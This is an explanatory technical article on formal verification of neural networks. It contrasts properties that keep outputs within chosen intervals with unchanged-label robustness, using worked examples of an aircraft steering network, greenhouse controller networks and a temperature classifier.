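# Output-interval properties and unchanged-label robustness in neural network verification

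## What it means to verify a property of a neural network

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained neural network behaves in a stated way on every input from a stated set. A proof covers all of these inputs, even if there are infinitely many, while testing checks only a sample. Most of the interest comes from fields where a single bad output can cause serious harm, such as aviation, vehicle control and medical diagnosis.

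Verifying a neural network requires a written statement of how it must behave. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat correctly, which is why people train networks for such tasks instead of programming them. Nobody can therefore prove that such a network is fully correct, but people can state partial requirements, for instance that an output must stay between two numbers, or that a small change to a photograph must not change its label. These two requirements look similar on paper, but they suit different networks, and a proof of one can be much more or less useful than a proof of the other.

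### Networks, scores and labels

In verification, a neural network is a function f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ that takes a vector of n real numbers and returns a vector of m real numbers. The entries of the input vector are its features, such as pixel intensities or a distance and a speed. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds constants, and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common such function in verification work is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

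Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, the paper that introduced the verifier ReluVal, use a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It belongs to an imaginary unmanned aircraft. The inputs are the distance x to an intruding aircraft and the angle y at which the intruder approaches, and the single output is a steering angle:

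f(x, y) = ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y).

When both sums are positive, the two ReLUs leave them unchanged and the formula reduces to x + 2y, so the input (5, 3) gives a steering angle of 11. This output is a quantity, and its size matters. The same is true of the outputs of the regression networks that approximate physical systems in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026).

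A classifier, by contrast, needs a further step to turn its output into a label. Its output vector holds one score per class, and the label is usually the class with the largest score. In Albarghouthi's notation, class(0.8, 0.2) = 1 and class(0.3, 0.7) = 2, assuming no ties. Some networks choose the lowest score instead, including the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, a standard test case in which the classes are steering advice. Either way, reducing the scores to a label discards information about how far apart they were. Scores of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.51, 0.49) give the same label, but a slight disturbance could change the label only in the second case.

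### The general form of a property

Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, reduce all of this to one pattern. A property names a set X of inputs, the input region, and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and it holds when

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

Albarghouthi borrows terms from program verification, calling the condition on the input a precondition and the condition on the output a postcondition. His specification language also allows statements about several networks, such as the claim that a small network always agrees with the large one it replaces, but most verification work concerns one network and one input at a time.

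Wang and colleagues require their toy network's steering angle to be at most 20 whenever the distance x is between 4 and 6 and the angle of approach y is between 1 and 5. X is the set of those distances and angles, and Y is the set of numbers up to 20. Both sums are positive throughout X, so the output is x + 2y, which ranges from 4 + 2 = 6 to 6 + 10 = 16, and the property holds. It is an output-interval property because it requires an output to stay within stated bounds.

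Properties of labels fit the same pattern, even though f returns only scores. To express the requirement that a classifier give class c to every input near a reference input x₀, Liu and colleagues take X to be the inputs within a distance ε of x₀, and Y to be the score vectors in which the score of c exceeds every other score. If c is the class that the network assigns to x₀, this property is unchanged-label robustness. It is the main property studied in the literature on classifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes it as perhaps the most famous safety property, and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) gives label preservation as the usual property of interest in classification.

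### Intervals, boxes and balls

An interval [l, u] is the set of numbers from l to u. A box has one interval for each coordinate, so the input region of the toy property, [4, 6] × [1, 5], is a box in two dimensions. Its centre is (5, 3), and it extends 1 either side of the centre in distance and 2 in angle.

An L-infinity ball of radius ε around x₀ contains every point x for which |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε in every coordinate i. Liu and colleagues note that this ball is a box with equal sides. No single radius around the reference input (5, 3) reproduces the original box in the toy property. A radius of 1 gives [4, 6] × [2, 4], which leaves out some of the property's angles. A radius of 2 gives [3, 7] × [1, 5], which includes all of the angles but also distances outside the property's range.

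The equal-sided shape suits images, where every coordinate is a pixel on the same scale and ε is the most that any pixel may change. It is awkward when one feature is a distance in feet and another an angle in radians, but a change of units fixes this. If we measure each feature from the centre of its interval, in multiples of half the interval's width, any box of positive width becomes an L-infinity ball of radius 1. The weights and constants of the network's first layer can absorb the change of units, so a method that handles balls can also handle boxes.

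Other distances give balls of other shapes. The Euclidean (L2) ball is round and lies inside the L-infinity ball of the same radius, so a property proved over the L-infinity ball also holds over the L2 ball, as Wang and colleagues observe. A counterexample found in the L-infinity ball may not apply to the L2 ball, because it may lie in a corner outside the L2 ball.

### Counterexamples, and why tests are not proofs

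A counterexample is an input inside X whose output falls outside Y, and a single one refutes the property. If we widen the toy input region to the ball of radius 4 around (5, 3), which is [1, 9] × [−1, 7], and keep the limit of 20, the property becomes false. The region now contains the point (9, 7), where the output is 39 − 16 = 23.

Random testing could easily miss this, because the inputs that break the limit form a small triangle in one corner, with about 3.5% of the region's area. If 20 tests were drawn uniformly at random, all of them would miss the triangle about half the time. This example has only two features. An image has hundreds or thousands, and the inputs that break the limit may take up a far smaller share of the space. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) make the general objection in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*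 that a test checks one input vector and leaves the rest of the set unexamined.

A search that follows the network's gradients towards bad outputs does better than random sampling, but it can also miss counterexamples. Wang and colleagues ran one such attack, published by Carlini and Wagner in 2017, on 40 ACAS Xu properties that were false. It found counterexamples for 24 of them when started from 50 random seeds, and for only 6 when started from 10. ReluVal found counterexamples for all 40. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that stronger searches have not closed this gap. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small classifiers to misclassify chosen points while behaving robustly nearby, then attacked them with a gradient search of 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps and with a suite of further attacks. The attacks missed 206 planted counterexamples. On the two networks where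 Zhou and colleagues measured the distance, the planted points lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classified correctly, in balls of radius 0.5 and 0.2. These results show that a long and competent search can find no counterexample even when the property is false. They don't show how often ordinary networks contain such points, because the benchmark kept only the counterexamples that the attacks had missed.

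### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property or find a counterexample. It reports that the property holds, that it fails, or that the outcome is unknown. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it accepts as input.

Definitions of completeness vary slightly. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) define a complete verifier as one that answers "true" for every true property. They note that, under this definition, a search for counterexamples that answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete. Such a search is not sound, because failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Completeness is therefore of interest mainly in a verifier that is already sound.

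Many sound verifiers give up completeness for speed. They compute a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on X, but this set may be too large. For the original toy property, plain interval arithmetic yields [0, 22], while the true output range is [6, 16]. Because 22 exceeds the limit of 20, a verifier using only this calculation must answer "unknown", even though the property holds. A complete verifier then splits the problem into cases, for example according to whether a given ReLU receives a positive or a negative number. With k ReLUs there may be up to 2ᵏ combinations. Deciding robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every instance, and a complete verifier may take too long to be practical. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner,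 Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark whose proposer first ran the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 robustness properties of image classifiers. After 1,000 seconds on each, 2,994 remained undecided.

Soundness is also a theorem about an algorithm, and the program that implements the algorithm may contain mistakes. Zhou and colleagues gave their planted false properties to four verifiers and obtained false proofs from three of them: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared library that mishandled one kind of pooling layer, and the library's developers have since fixed the problem. At the 2026 competition, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. Even so, the organisers' table of incorrect results lists eight of the thirteen tools, including α,β-CROWN with one entry. The table also counts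 missing counterexamples, so not every entry is a false proof. However, when tools disagreed, the organisers put the burden of proof on whichever tool reported a violation, so a false proof could go unnoticed if nobody produced a valid counterexample.

The function that a verifier analyses can also differ from the one that runs. Proofs generally concern exact real arithmetic, whereas deployed networks round their numbers, so their results depend on precision and the order of operations. For example, Szász and colleagues note that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision. They built networks that exploit such differences to change their behaviour in particular computing environments, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Networks designed by an attacker are a worst case, but rounding can also invalidate a proof about an ordinary network when the proven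 margin is small.

### ReluVal's departure from image robustness

Wang and colleagues contrast bounded outputs with unchanged labels when describing the attacker they consider. They begin with the attacker familiar from work on images, who looks for the smallest change to a given image that alters its label. A network is robust in this sense if no change within a certain distance alters the label. They then depart from this setup in two ways.

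In the ReluVal paper, Wang and colleagues give each input feature its own interval instead of bounding the overall perturbation by a single norm. For networks whose outputs are not explicit labels, they "do not require the predicted label to remain the same" and allow properties with "arbitrary output intervals". They still test whether the label stays the same for a classifier of handwritten digits, and prove 956 of 1,000 images safe at the smallest radius tried. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) later classified ReluVal's output bounds as an "interval property".

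The input region and the output condition can change independently. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) sets separate lower and upper bounds for each input but still requires a fixed class. One benchmark at the 2026 competition uses the equal-sided region [−2, 2]² but tests whether a network's single output stays above or below a given number. The output change is more fundamental, because rescaling the features can turn a box into a ball, but no rescaling can turn a limit on one score into a comparison between scores.

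ReluVal's attacker controls part of the situation the network observes. Wang and colleagues imagine a hostile aircraft that can fly at any speed from 0 to 500 mph. If the network gives bad advice for one angle of approach, a pilot who knows this can fly in at that angle. The input region therefore describes everything the attacker can do, and may span a large part of the network's working range. An attacker who alters an image, by contrast, must start from a harmless input and disguise a small change to it.

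The word "attacker" is too narrow because a property can include inputs that an attacker does not control. For example, a collision-avoidance network takes the speed of its own aircraft as an input, and the intruder has no control over that speed. A proof holds for every input in the region, whether it results from malice, accident or ordinary traffic. It does not cover inputs outside the region, so a guarantee for intruder speeds up to 500 mph does not apply to an intruder at 520 mph.

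## Properties that keep outputs within chosen intervals

An output-interval property consists of an input region X, one output j of a network f, and two numbers l ≤ u. It holds when

l ≤ fⱼ(x) ≤ u for every x in X.

In the general form of a property, Y is the set of all output vectors whose j-th entry lies between l and u. Either bound may be infinite, which removes the limit on that side. People choose l and u for reasons outside the network, such as the most power a cable can carry, so the bounds need not match the network's actual outputs.

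### Forms of the property

Imagine a small network that heats and ventilates a greenhouse. Its input is the indoor temperature t in degrees Celsius. Its outputs are the heater power p in kilowatts and the fan speed s in revolutions per minute (rpm):

p(t) = ½ ReLU(26 − t),  s(t) = 200 + 50 ReLU(t − 20).

The heater runs at 8 kW when the greenhouse is at 10 °C and switches off at 26 °C. The fan runs at 200 rpm up to 20 °C, then speeds up, reaching 700 rpm at 30 °C. The input region is all temperatures from 10 to 30 °C.

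If the heater's cable can carry 9 kW, the natural property is an upper limit, p(t) ≤ 9, which holds because the power never exceeds 8 kW. A lower limit, s(t) ≥ 150, keeps the air moving and also holds. A one-sided limit permits any value in the other direction. For example, Wang and colleagues write their aircraft property as f(x, y) ∈ [−∞, 20], which a steering angle of −500 would satisfy.

The two-sided property 0 ≤ p(t) ≤ 9 also excludes negative power, which a real heater could not deliver. A verifier can prove the lower and upper limits separately.

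A box puts an interval on each of several outputs, for example p in [0, 9] and s in [150, 750]. It holds exactly when each interval holds on its own, so it cannot express a limit on a combination of outputs. Suppose that the fan draws 1 kW for every 500 rpm and that the greenhouse's supply can deliver 9 kW in total. The network stays within this limit, since p + s/500 peaks at 8.4 kW, at 10 °C. The separate ranges of the two outputs are not enough to show this, because they allow 8 kW for the heater and 1.4 kW for the fan, or 9.4 kW in total, although the network never runs both at full power at the same time.

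We can state the limit on the total by adding a final layer that computes p + s/500 and putting an upper limit on this new output. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, work with weighted sums of outputs in general. They suggest adding layers to approximate nonlinear quantities, such as the square of an output. A proof about the original quantity must then allow for the approximation error.

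Sometimes the acceptable values form a union of intervals. If the fan's mounting resonates between 400 and 450 rpm, the speed must lie in [150, 400] or [450, 750]. The greenhouse network violates this property because it sets the fan to 425 rpm at 24.5 °C. Retraining cannot fix this as long as the fan must run slowly in the cold and fast in the heat, because ReLU networks are continuous. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska point out in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) that a continuous network reaches every value between its lowest and highest output. A fan speed that goes from 200 to 700 rpm must therefore pass through the forbidden band at some temperature.

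The same argument applies to any connected input region, such as a box or a ball. Over such a region, a continuous network's outputs stay within a union of separate intervals only if they all lie in one of them, so a verifier can check the intervals one at a time. A designer who wants to use both bands needs something besides the continuous network, such as a switch that skips the resonant speeds.

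The ends of the interval can also depend on the input. A grower may want the heater to taper off as the greenhouse warms, with power of at most ½(30 − t), which is 10 kW at 10 °C and zero at 30 °C. The network respects this limit at every temperature in the region. However, comparing the highest power (8 kW) with the lowest limit (0 kW) would suggest otherwise, because these two values occur at different temperatures. The remedy is to bound the difference

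g(t) = p(t) − ½(30 − t)

and require g(t) ≤ 0. This difference is −2 up to 26 °C and then rises to 0 at 30 °C, so the property holds. A ReLU network can carry its input through to the last layer, because t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t). So g is the output of a slightly larger ReLU network, and the varying limit on p has become a fixed limit on g.

### Finding a range and checking an interval

Output range analysis finds the smallest interval that contains every output over the input region. An interval check instead starts with given bounds l and u and decides whether [l, u] contains every output. For the greenhouse heater, the range is [0, 8], and a check of [0, 9] succeeds.

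Knowing the exact range of an output over an input region is enough to decide every interval property for that output and region. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* that if the outputs are known to lie in [α, β], the property with bounds [a, b] holds when [α, β] ⊆ [a, b]. If [α, β] is the exact range and is not contained in [a, b], the property is false, because a continuous network on a closed, bounded region attains its highest and lowest values.

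Tools often compute a range only to within a tolerance. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, require an interval [ℓ, u] that contains every output and whose ends lie within δ of the true minimum and maximum. If such a tool, with δ = 0.1, reports an upper end of 8.05 kW for the heater, the true maximum lies between 7.95 and 8.05 kW. This proves a limit of 9 kW and refutes a limit of 7 kW, but it leaves a limit of exactly 8 kW undecided, even though that limit holds.

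Many verifiers accept only the interval check. According to *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026), a user of α,β-CROWN supplies the function, a box of inputs, a candidate set of outputs and a time limit. The check is often easier than finding the range, because a rough bound may be good enough. In the aircraft example, plain interval arithmetic gave [0, 22], which is too wide to prove that the steering angle is at most 20. Wang and colleagues prove it by splitting the input region in two. Interval arithmetic then gives [2, 16] for angles of approach from 1 to 3 and [6, 20] for angles from 3 to 5, so the steering angle never exceeds 20. The proof does not require finding the true maximum, which is 16.

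A check can also stop at the first output above u. Strong and colleagues note that a program searching for the maximum must continue, because a larger output may exist elsewhere.

A check is harder when the chosen bounds are close to the true range. Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), checked a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. They proved in 0.8 seconds that its predictions stay within ±0.65 m, using a single coarse approximation of the network. The tightest interval they proved, ±0.575 m, took 6.2 seconds and 11 rounds of refinement. Refuting ±0.55 m took 6.9 seconds, while refuting ±0.35 m took only 2 seconds. The network had only three hidden neurons, but the reason for the pattern is general. An approximation with a small error can settle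 a bound far from the true maximum, but a bound near the maximum requires a better approximation. Output range analysis always needs this accuracy because it has to resolve the region near the maximum.

Checking that outputs stay within chosen bounds is not always faster than computing their extreme values. Some verifiers compute the exact set of outputs as k convex pieces. Strong and colleagues count one linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints that computers solve efficiently) per piece to find the maximum of an output, and ℓ per piece to check that the pieces satisfy ℓ linear conditions. They therefore expect finding a maximum to be faster in some cases. This advantage disappears for a two-sided interval on one output, because checking both ends takes 2k linear programs, and so does finding both the minimum and the maximum.

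Repeated checks can also find a range. If the maximum lies somewhere in an interval of width 10, a check at the midpoint halves that width, and ten checks reduce it to about 0.01. Dutta and colleagues had to use repeated checks with the verifier Reluplex because it "does not compute intervals". On six networks trained to imitate known functions, their own tool, Sherlock, found every range within ten minutes, while Reluplex failed to finish four of them within an hour. This suggests that repeated checking is a slow way to find a range, but it does not show how Reluplex would perform on a single check with bounds chosen in advance. Strong and colleagues made a closer comparison by building the search for a maximum into Marabou, a verifier that uses the same algorithm as Reluplex. With two hours for each of 180 maximisation problems from the ACAS Xu networks, the modified version solved 97,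 and repeated checks with the ordinary version solved 82.

### The early history of output bounds

Work on output bounds is older than the literature on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* traces adversarial examples to a 2014 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994), Thrun attached an interval to each unit of a network and used linear programming to remove values that could not occur together. Thrun wanted to explain networks by extracting if-then rules from them, but also proved each rule.

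A typical rule was that every input in a certain box belongs to class C, meaning that a single output exceeds a threshold θ. To prove it, Thrun assumed that the output lay in the interval [0, θ] and showed that this was impossible for inputs in the box, which established θ as a lower limit on the output. One network modelled a robot arm mounted on a table. Under one rule for this network, the arm was clear of the table whenever its second joint angle was at most 90.5° and its third at most 27.3°. That rule covered 17.1% of all joint configurations. Configurations near the table needed much smaller boxes, and even 10,000 rules covered only 84.4% of the space.

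Pulina and Tacchella define a network as safe if its output lies in an interval [l, h] for every input it can receive. They have in mind outputs such as the reach of a robot, the share of an ingredient in a mixture and the dose of a drug. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls their paper the seminal contribution to the field. Pulina and Tacchella believed that nobody had investigated formal verification of this kind of learned function before, and they do not cite Thrun.

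Pulina and Tacchella's robot-arm network also shows that a low average error does not rule out a large error on some inputs. They trained it on 141 positions, all within ±0.35 m, and estimated its typical error on unseen positions at 0.024 m. They therefore expected its predictions to stay within ±0.35 m, but the tightest interval they could prove was 64% wider. For one set of joint angles, the network predicted 0.484 m when the true position was 0.17 m. After adding that case and a similar one to the training data, they could prove that the new network's predictions stayed within ±0.355 m. However, they report that retraining with a single added example sometimes left them unable to prove bounds they had proved before.

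Output range analysis came later, when adversarial examples were already a major topic. Dutta, Jha and colleagues published *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* in 2018, following a 2017 version. Their motivating cases were still physical systems, in which an out-of-bounds output could lock a robotic arm or push a car's throttle beyond its rated limit. In the 2017 version, they computed that a network trained to stabilise a simulated system would issue commands between −2.68772 and 3.00263 for every starting state in a given box. They also applied the method to a handwritten-digit classifier and used the ranges of its ten scores to show that changes to one block of pixels could not alter the label.

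*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, by Huang and colleagues, defines a more general output bound called the "interval property", named after the interval-based methods that compute it. This is a convex set that contains every output over the input region, and the verification problem is to decide whether a given convex set does so. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so intervals and boxes are convex, as are many other shapes. The ideal in the survey is the convex hull of the outputs, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all.

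With several outputs, the convex hull can be much more informative than a box. As the greenhouse warms, the pair (p, s) moves in straight lines from (8, 200) to (3, 200), then to (0, 500) and then to (0, 700). The smallest box around these outputs includes the corner (8, 700), which causes the false alarm of 9.4 kW about the power supply. The convex hull excludes that corner and gives the correct peak of 8.4 kW. The hull gives the exact maximum of any weighted sum of the outputs.

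Huang and colleagues distinguish the interval property from output reachability, which requires the given set to equal the set of outputs. The heater satisfies the interval property for [0, 9] but not output reachability, because it never produces 8.5 kW. Only [0, 8] satisfies both. The interval property is the appropriate one for a safety limit, because a heater doesn't have to use all the power it is allowed.

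### What a proved interval leaves open

An output can move anywhere inside the proved interval, however abruptly. Consider a different heater network,

q(t) = ReLU(9 − 900 ReLU(t − 20)).

A network that runs the heater at 9 kW up to 20 °C and switches it off by 20.01 °C satisfies 0 ≤ q(t) ≤ 9 over the whole input region, as the original network does. Yet a change of 0.01 °C in the thermometer reading can switch the heater from full power to off. A network that always requests 5 kW, even at 30 °C, also satisfies the property.

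A narrower interval over a smaller region can rule out the jump. For temperatures between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, we might require a power between 2.5 and 3.5 kW. The original network passes, with outputs from 2.75 to 3.25 kW, and the switching network fails. In general, if all outputs over a region lie in an interval of width w, no two differ by more than w. Covering the whole working range requires many regions, and someone must choose bounds for each. The greenhouse needs 20 regions, each one degree wide. A network with five inputs, each divided into 20 parts, would need 3.2 million regions.

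The alternative is to limit the change directly, by requiring

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for every x₁ and x₂ in X,

where ‖x₁ − x₂‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The smallest L for which this holds is the network's Lipschitz constant on X. It is ½ kW per degree for the original heater network and 900 kW per degree for the switching one, so a limit of 1 kW per degree separates them without any division into regions. Bounded-change robustness is a more modest requirement that compares each output only with the output at one reference input.

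A limit on change also yields intervals. As the survey by Huang and colleagues shows, if L is the Lipschitz constant and x lies within a distance d of x₀, then f(x) lies between f(x₀) − Ld and f(x₀) + Ld. At 20 °C the original network requests 3 kW, so within half a degree its output lies between 2.75 and 3.25 kW, which is the exact range in this case. The calculation needs a known output f(x₀), because a limit on change alone cannot keep the output within safe bounds. For example, a network that always requests 50 kW has a Lipschitz constant of zero.

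None of these proofs covers inputs outside the region. If a broken thermometer reads −50 °C, the original greenhouse network outputs 38 kW, more than four times what the cable can carry. Extending the region would help only a little, because the network's output reaches the 9 kW limit at 8 °C and exceeds it at every lower temperature.

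## Robustness as an unchanged label

A network has unchanged-label robustness at a reference input x₀ with radius ε if it assigns every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε the same class as x₀. A classifier's label can change even when all its scores stay within narrow limits, because the label depends only on which score is largest.

### Margins and ties

Write mⱼ(x) for the margin of class c over class j, which is the score of c at x minus the score of j at x. Class c has the largest score throughout the ball exactly when

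mⱼ(x) > 0 for every class j ≠ c and every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε.

A network with K classes has K − 1 such conditions, so a ten-class network has nine margins to check. A verifier can prove the conditions one at a time, and any input that makes a margin zero or negative is a counterexample.

Imagine a classifier that describes the greenhouse as cold, mild or hot from its temperature t, with the scores

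cold(t) = 16 − t,  mild(t) = 0,  hot(t) = t − 24.

At 19 °C the scores for "cold", "mild" and "hot" are −3, 0 and −5, so the label is "mild". At temperature t, the margin of "mild" is t − 16 over "cold" and 24 − t over "hot". Within 2 degrees of 19 °C these margins are at least 1 and 3, so the network is robust there with radius 2. Below 16 °C the label becomes "cold", so the network is not robust at 19 °C for any radius above 3.

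At exactly 16 °C, "cold" and "mild" tie. Many programs break ties in favour of whichever class is listed first, which would make robustness at radius 3 depend on the order of the classes. The strict inequality avoids this by counting every tie as a failure. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) also count a tie as a change of label, but they use "at least as high" instead of "higher" because they apply the condition to the competing class when they search for a counterexample. Using "at least as high" for class c in a proof would be a mistake, because a network that gives all classes the same score everywhere would then pass for every choice of c.

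### From finding adversarial examples to ruling them out

Interest in this property grew out of attacks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to class(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Solving this exactly is hard, so Szegedy and colleagues used an approximate optimisation method. For every network and every image they tried, it found a barely visible change that caused a misclassification. One network for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%, yet changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every training image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused it no errors. They suggested that these adversarial examples lie in small pockets that random sampling rarely hits.

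Such attacks approximate the pointwise robustness ρ of a network at x₀, which Bastani and colleagues defined as the smallest radius at which robustness fails (3 degrees for the greenhouse classifier at 19 °C). The adversarial frequency is the share of inputs for which ρ is at most a chosen ε. They wrote ρ exactly as the solution to a set of constraints, but the problem was intractable, so they searched only the area around x₀ where the network is linear. They also considered only the class with the second-highest score. Because of these restrictions, their estimate of ρ can be too large but not too small.

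Even so, it exposed a weakness in how people had been measuring progress. For a digit classifier and changes of up to 20 grey levels out of 255, the method of Szegedy and colleagues gave an adversarial frequency of 1.32%, while the new method gave 7.15%. Retraining the network on adversarial examples from the older method lowered that method's figure to 0.99%, but the new method still gave 6.97%, so the network had mostly learned to resist the older method's search.

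Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, aim to guarantee that a decision is safe rather than estimate how safe it is. They call a decision safe if the class stays the same throughout a region around the image. The region is infinite, so they search it in small steps and check the class after each one. The search can continue into deeper layers, with finer steps at each layer, and is set up so that safety in a deeper layer implies safety in the one before. If the class cannot change undetected between neighbouring steps, an exhaustive search that finds no misclassification proves that the decision is safe. Images have a natural smallest step because pixels take whole-number values. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* describes later work that uses a Lipschitz constant to guarantee that the steps are small enough.

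The drawback is the size of the search. Huang and colleagues reduce it by varying only the dimensions whose values lie furthest from their layer's average, and by treating separate features of an image as independent. The resulting proof does not cover changes to the other dimensions.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from certification. A verifier receives a radius and tries to prove robustness for it, while a certifier returns a radius for which robustness holds. One kind of certifier, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, which gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. Another kind relies on a network built to have a known Lipschitz constant. It evaluates the network only once, because dividing the top score's lead over the second-highest score by a multiple of that constant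 gives a safe radius.

A large lead alone does not make a label robust. On one photograph, Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network whose lead of 10.2 disappears within a distance of about 0.07, whereas a network with a controlled Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of about 0.24. They know of no transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with certificates at radii comparable to those of older image networks. They also describe a demonstration in which flaws in one certifier led it to report 98.42% of a set of test digits as robust at a radius where adversarial examples were widespread.

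### The network's own label and the correct one

Unchanged-label robustness compares a network's outputs with each other, not with the correct label. If a network labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, and does the same for every nearby image, it is robust at that photograph. A classifier that labels every image as a dog is robust at every input, for any radius. Brau and colleagues note that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Researchers usually address this by reporting robust accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the network is both correct and robust.

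This remedy assumes that the correct label is the same throughout the ball. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that people would give every image in the region the same class. If the ball is so large that it includes inputs with a different correct label, a network that is correct at x₀ and robust throughout the ball must misclassify those inputs.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that this had happened to a network with a valid proof. Its developers had proved that it correctly labels at least 87% of a standard set of handwritten test digits, even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 test digits, Tramèr and colleagues found a similar-looking image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it within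 the 0.4 limit. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand under the same limit, and 40 people labelled samples of the results.

At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37 of the 100 automatic images and for 88% of the handmade ones. The network mostly kept its original answers, in line with its robustness proof. On the automatic images, it matched the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct, but it covers images whose label ought to change.

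Training for robustness can make this failure more common. When alterations of at most 0.3 changed people's answers, an ordinary network gave the new answer 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 never did. The samples are small, and handwritten digits are an easy case in which researchers can reach unusually large radii. For colour photographs, most networks are not robust enough for the problem to appear.

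A smaller radius avoids the problem but excludes changes that should be harmless, such as moving a digit sideways by a few pixels, which completely alters many pixel values. When pixel distance does not match what people see, no radius avoids both problems. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that does match is as hard as the classification task. Such a distance would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, so one could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

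### Why a classifier cannot be robust everywhere

Robustness at one reference input can also rule out robustness at another. If a network gives different labels to two inputs that are at most 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both. The network cannot give that point both labels, so it cannot be robust at both inputs with radius ε. On the 0-to-1 pixel scale, the same uniform grey image is within a radius of 0.5 of every image, so no classifier could be robust with that radius at two images it labels differently.

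If a network is robust at every input with the same radius ε, and the input space is connected by paths, as a box is, then the network must give every input the same label. Any two inputs are joined by a path that can be divided into steps no longer than ε. Because the network is robust at the start of each step, the label cannot change during that step, so the two inputs have the same label.

If every point in a connected input space has a positive robustness radius, all points must have the same label, even if the radius varies from point to point. Each point with a given label has a small ball around it with the same label, so the set of points with that label is open. A connected space cannot be split into two or more non-empty, disjoint open sets. All images must also have the same label when pixels are restricted to whole numbers and the radius is at least one grey level, because any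 image can be changed into any other in steps of one grey level.

In the greenhouse example, the correct label changes at 16 and 24 °C. Any classifier that distinguishes cold from mild must change its label somewhere, and temperatures just either side of that point are almost identical. Robustness therefore can't be extended to the whole network by requiring the label to stay the same around every input. It can still be proved at selected reference inputs, which may all lie well away from such boundaries.

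Brau and colleagues describe a method that lets the network abstain by adding an extra class. The network outputs this class whenever the top score's lead is too small to certify the chosen radius. With a radius of 2 degrees, the greenhouse classifier could output "uncertain" between 14 and 18 °C and between 22 and 26 °C.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, keep the original labels but excuse changes where the network's confidence is low. Confidence here means the output of the softmax function, which turns scores y₁, …, y_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

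confidence in class i = exp(yᵢ) / (exp(y₁) + … + exp(y_K)).

The greenhouse classifier is about 95% confident in "mild" at 19 °C and 52% confident at 16.1 °C. Athavale and colleagues' property requires any two inputs x and x′ within a chosen tolerance of each other to have the same label if the confidence of the label at x is above a threshold κ. The greenhouse classifier satisfies this property for a tolerance of 1 degree and a threshold of 74%, because its confidence exceeds 74% only at temperatures more than 1 degree from a boundary.

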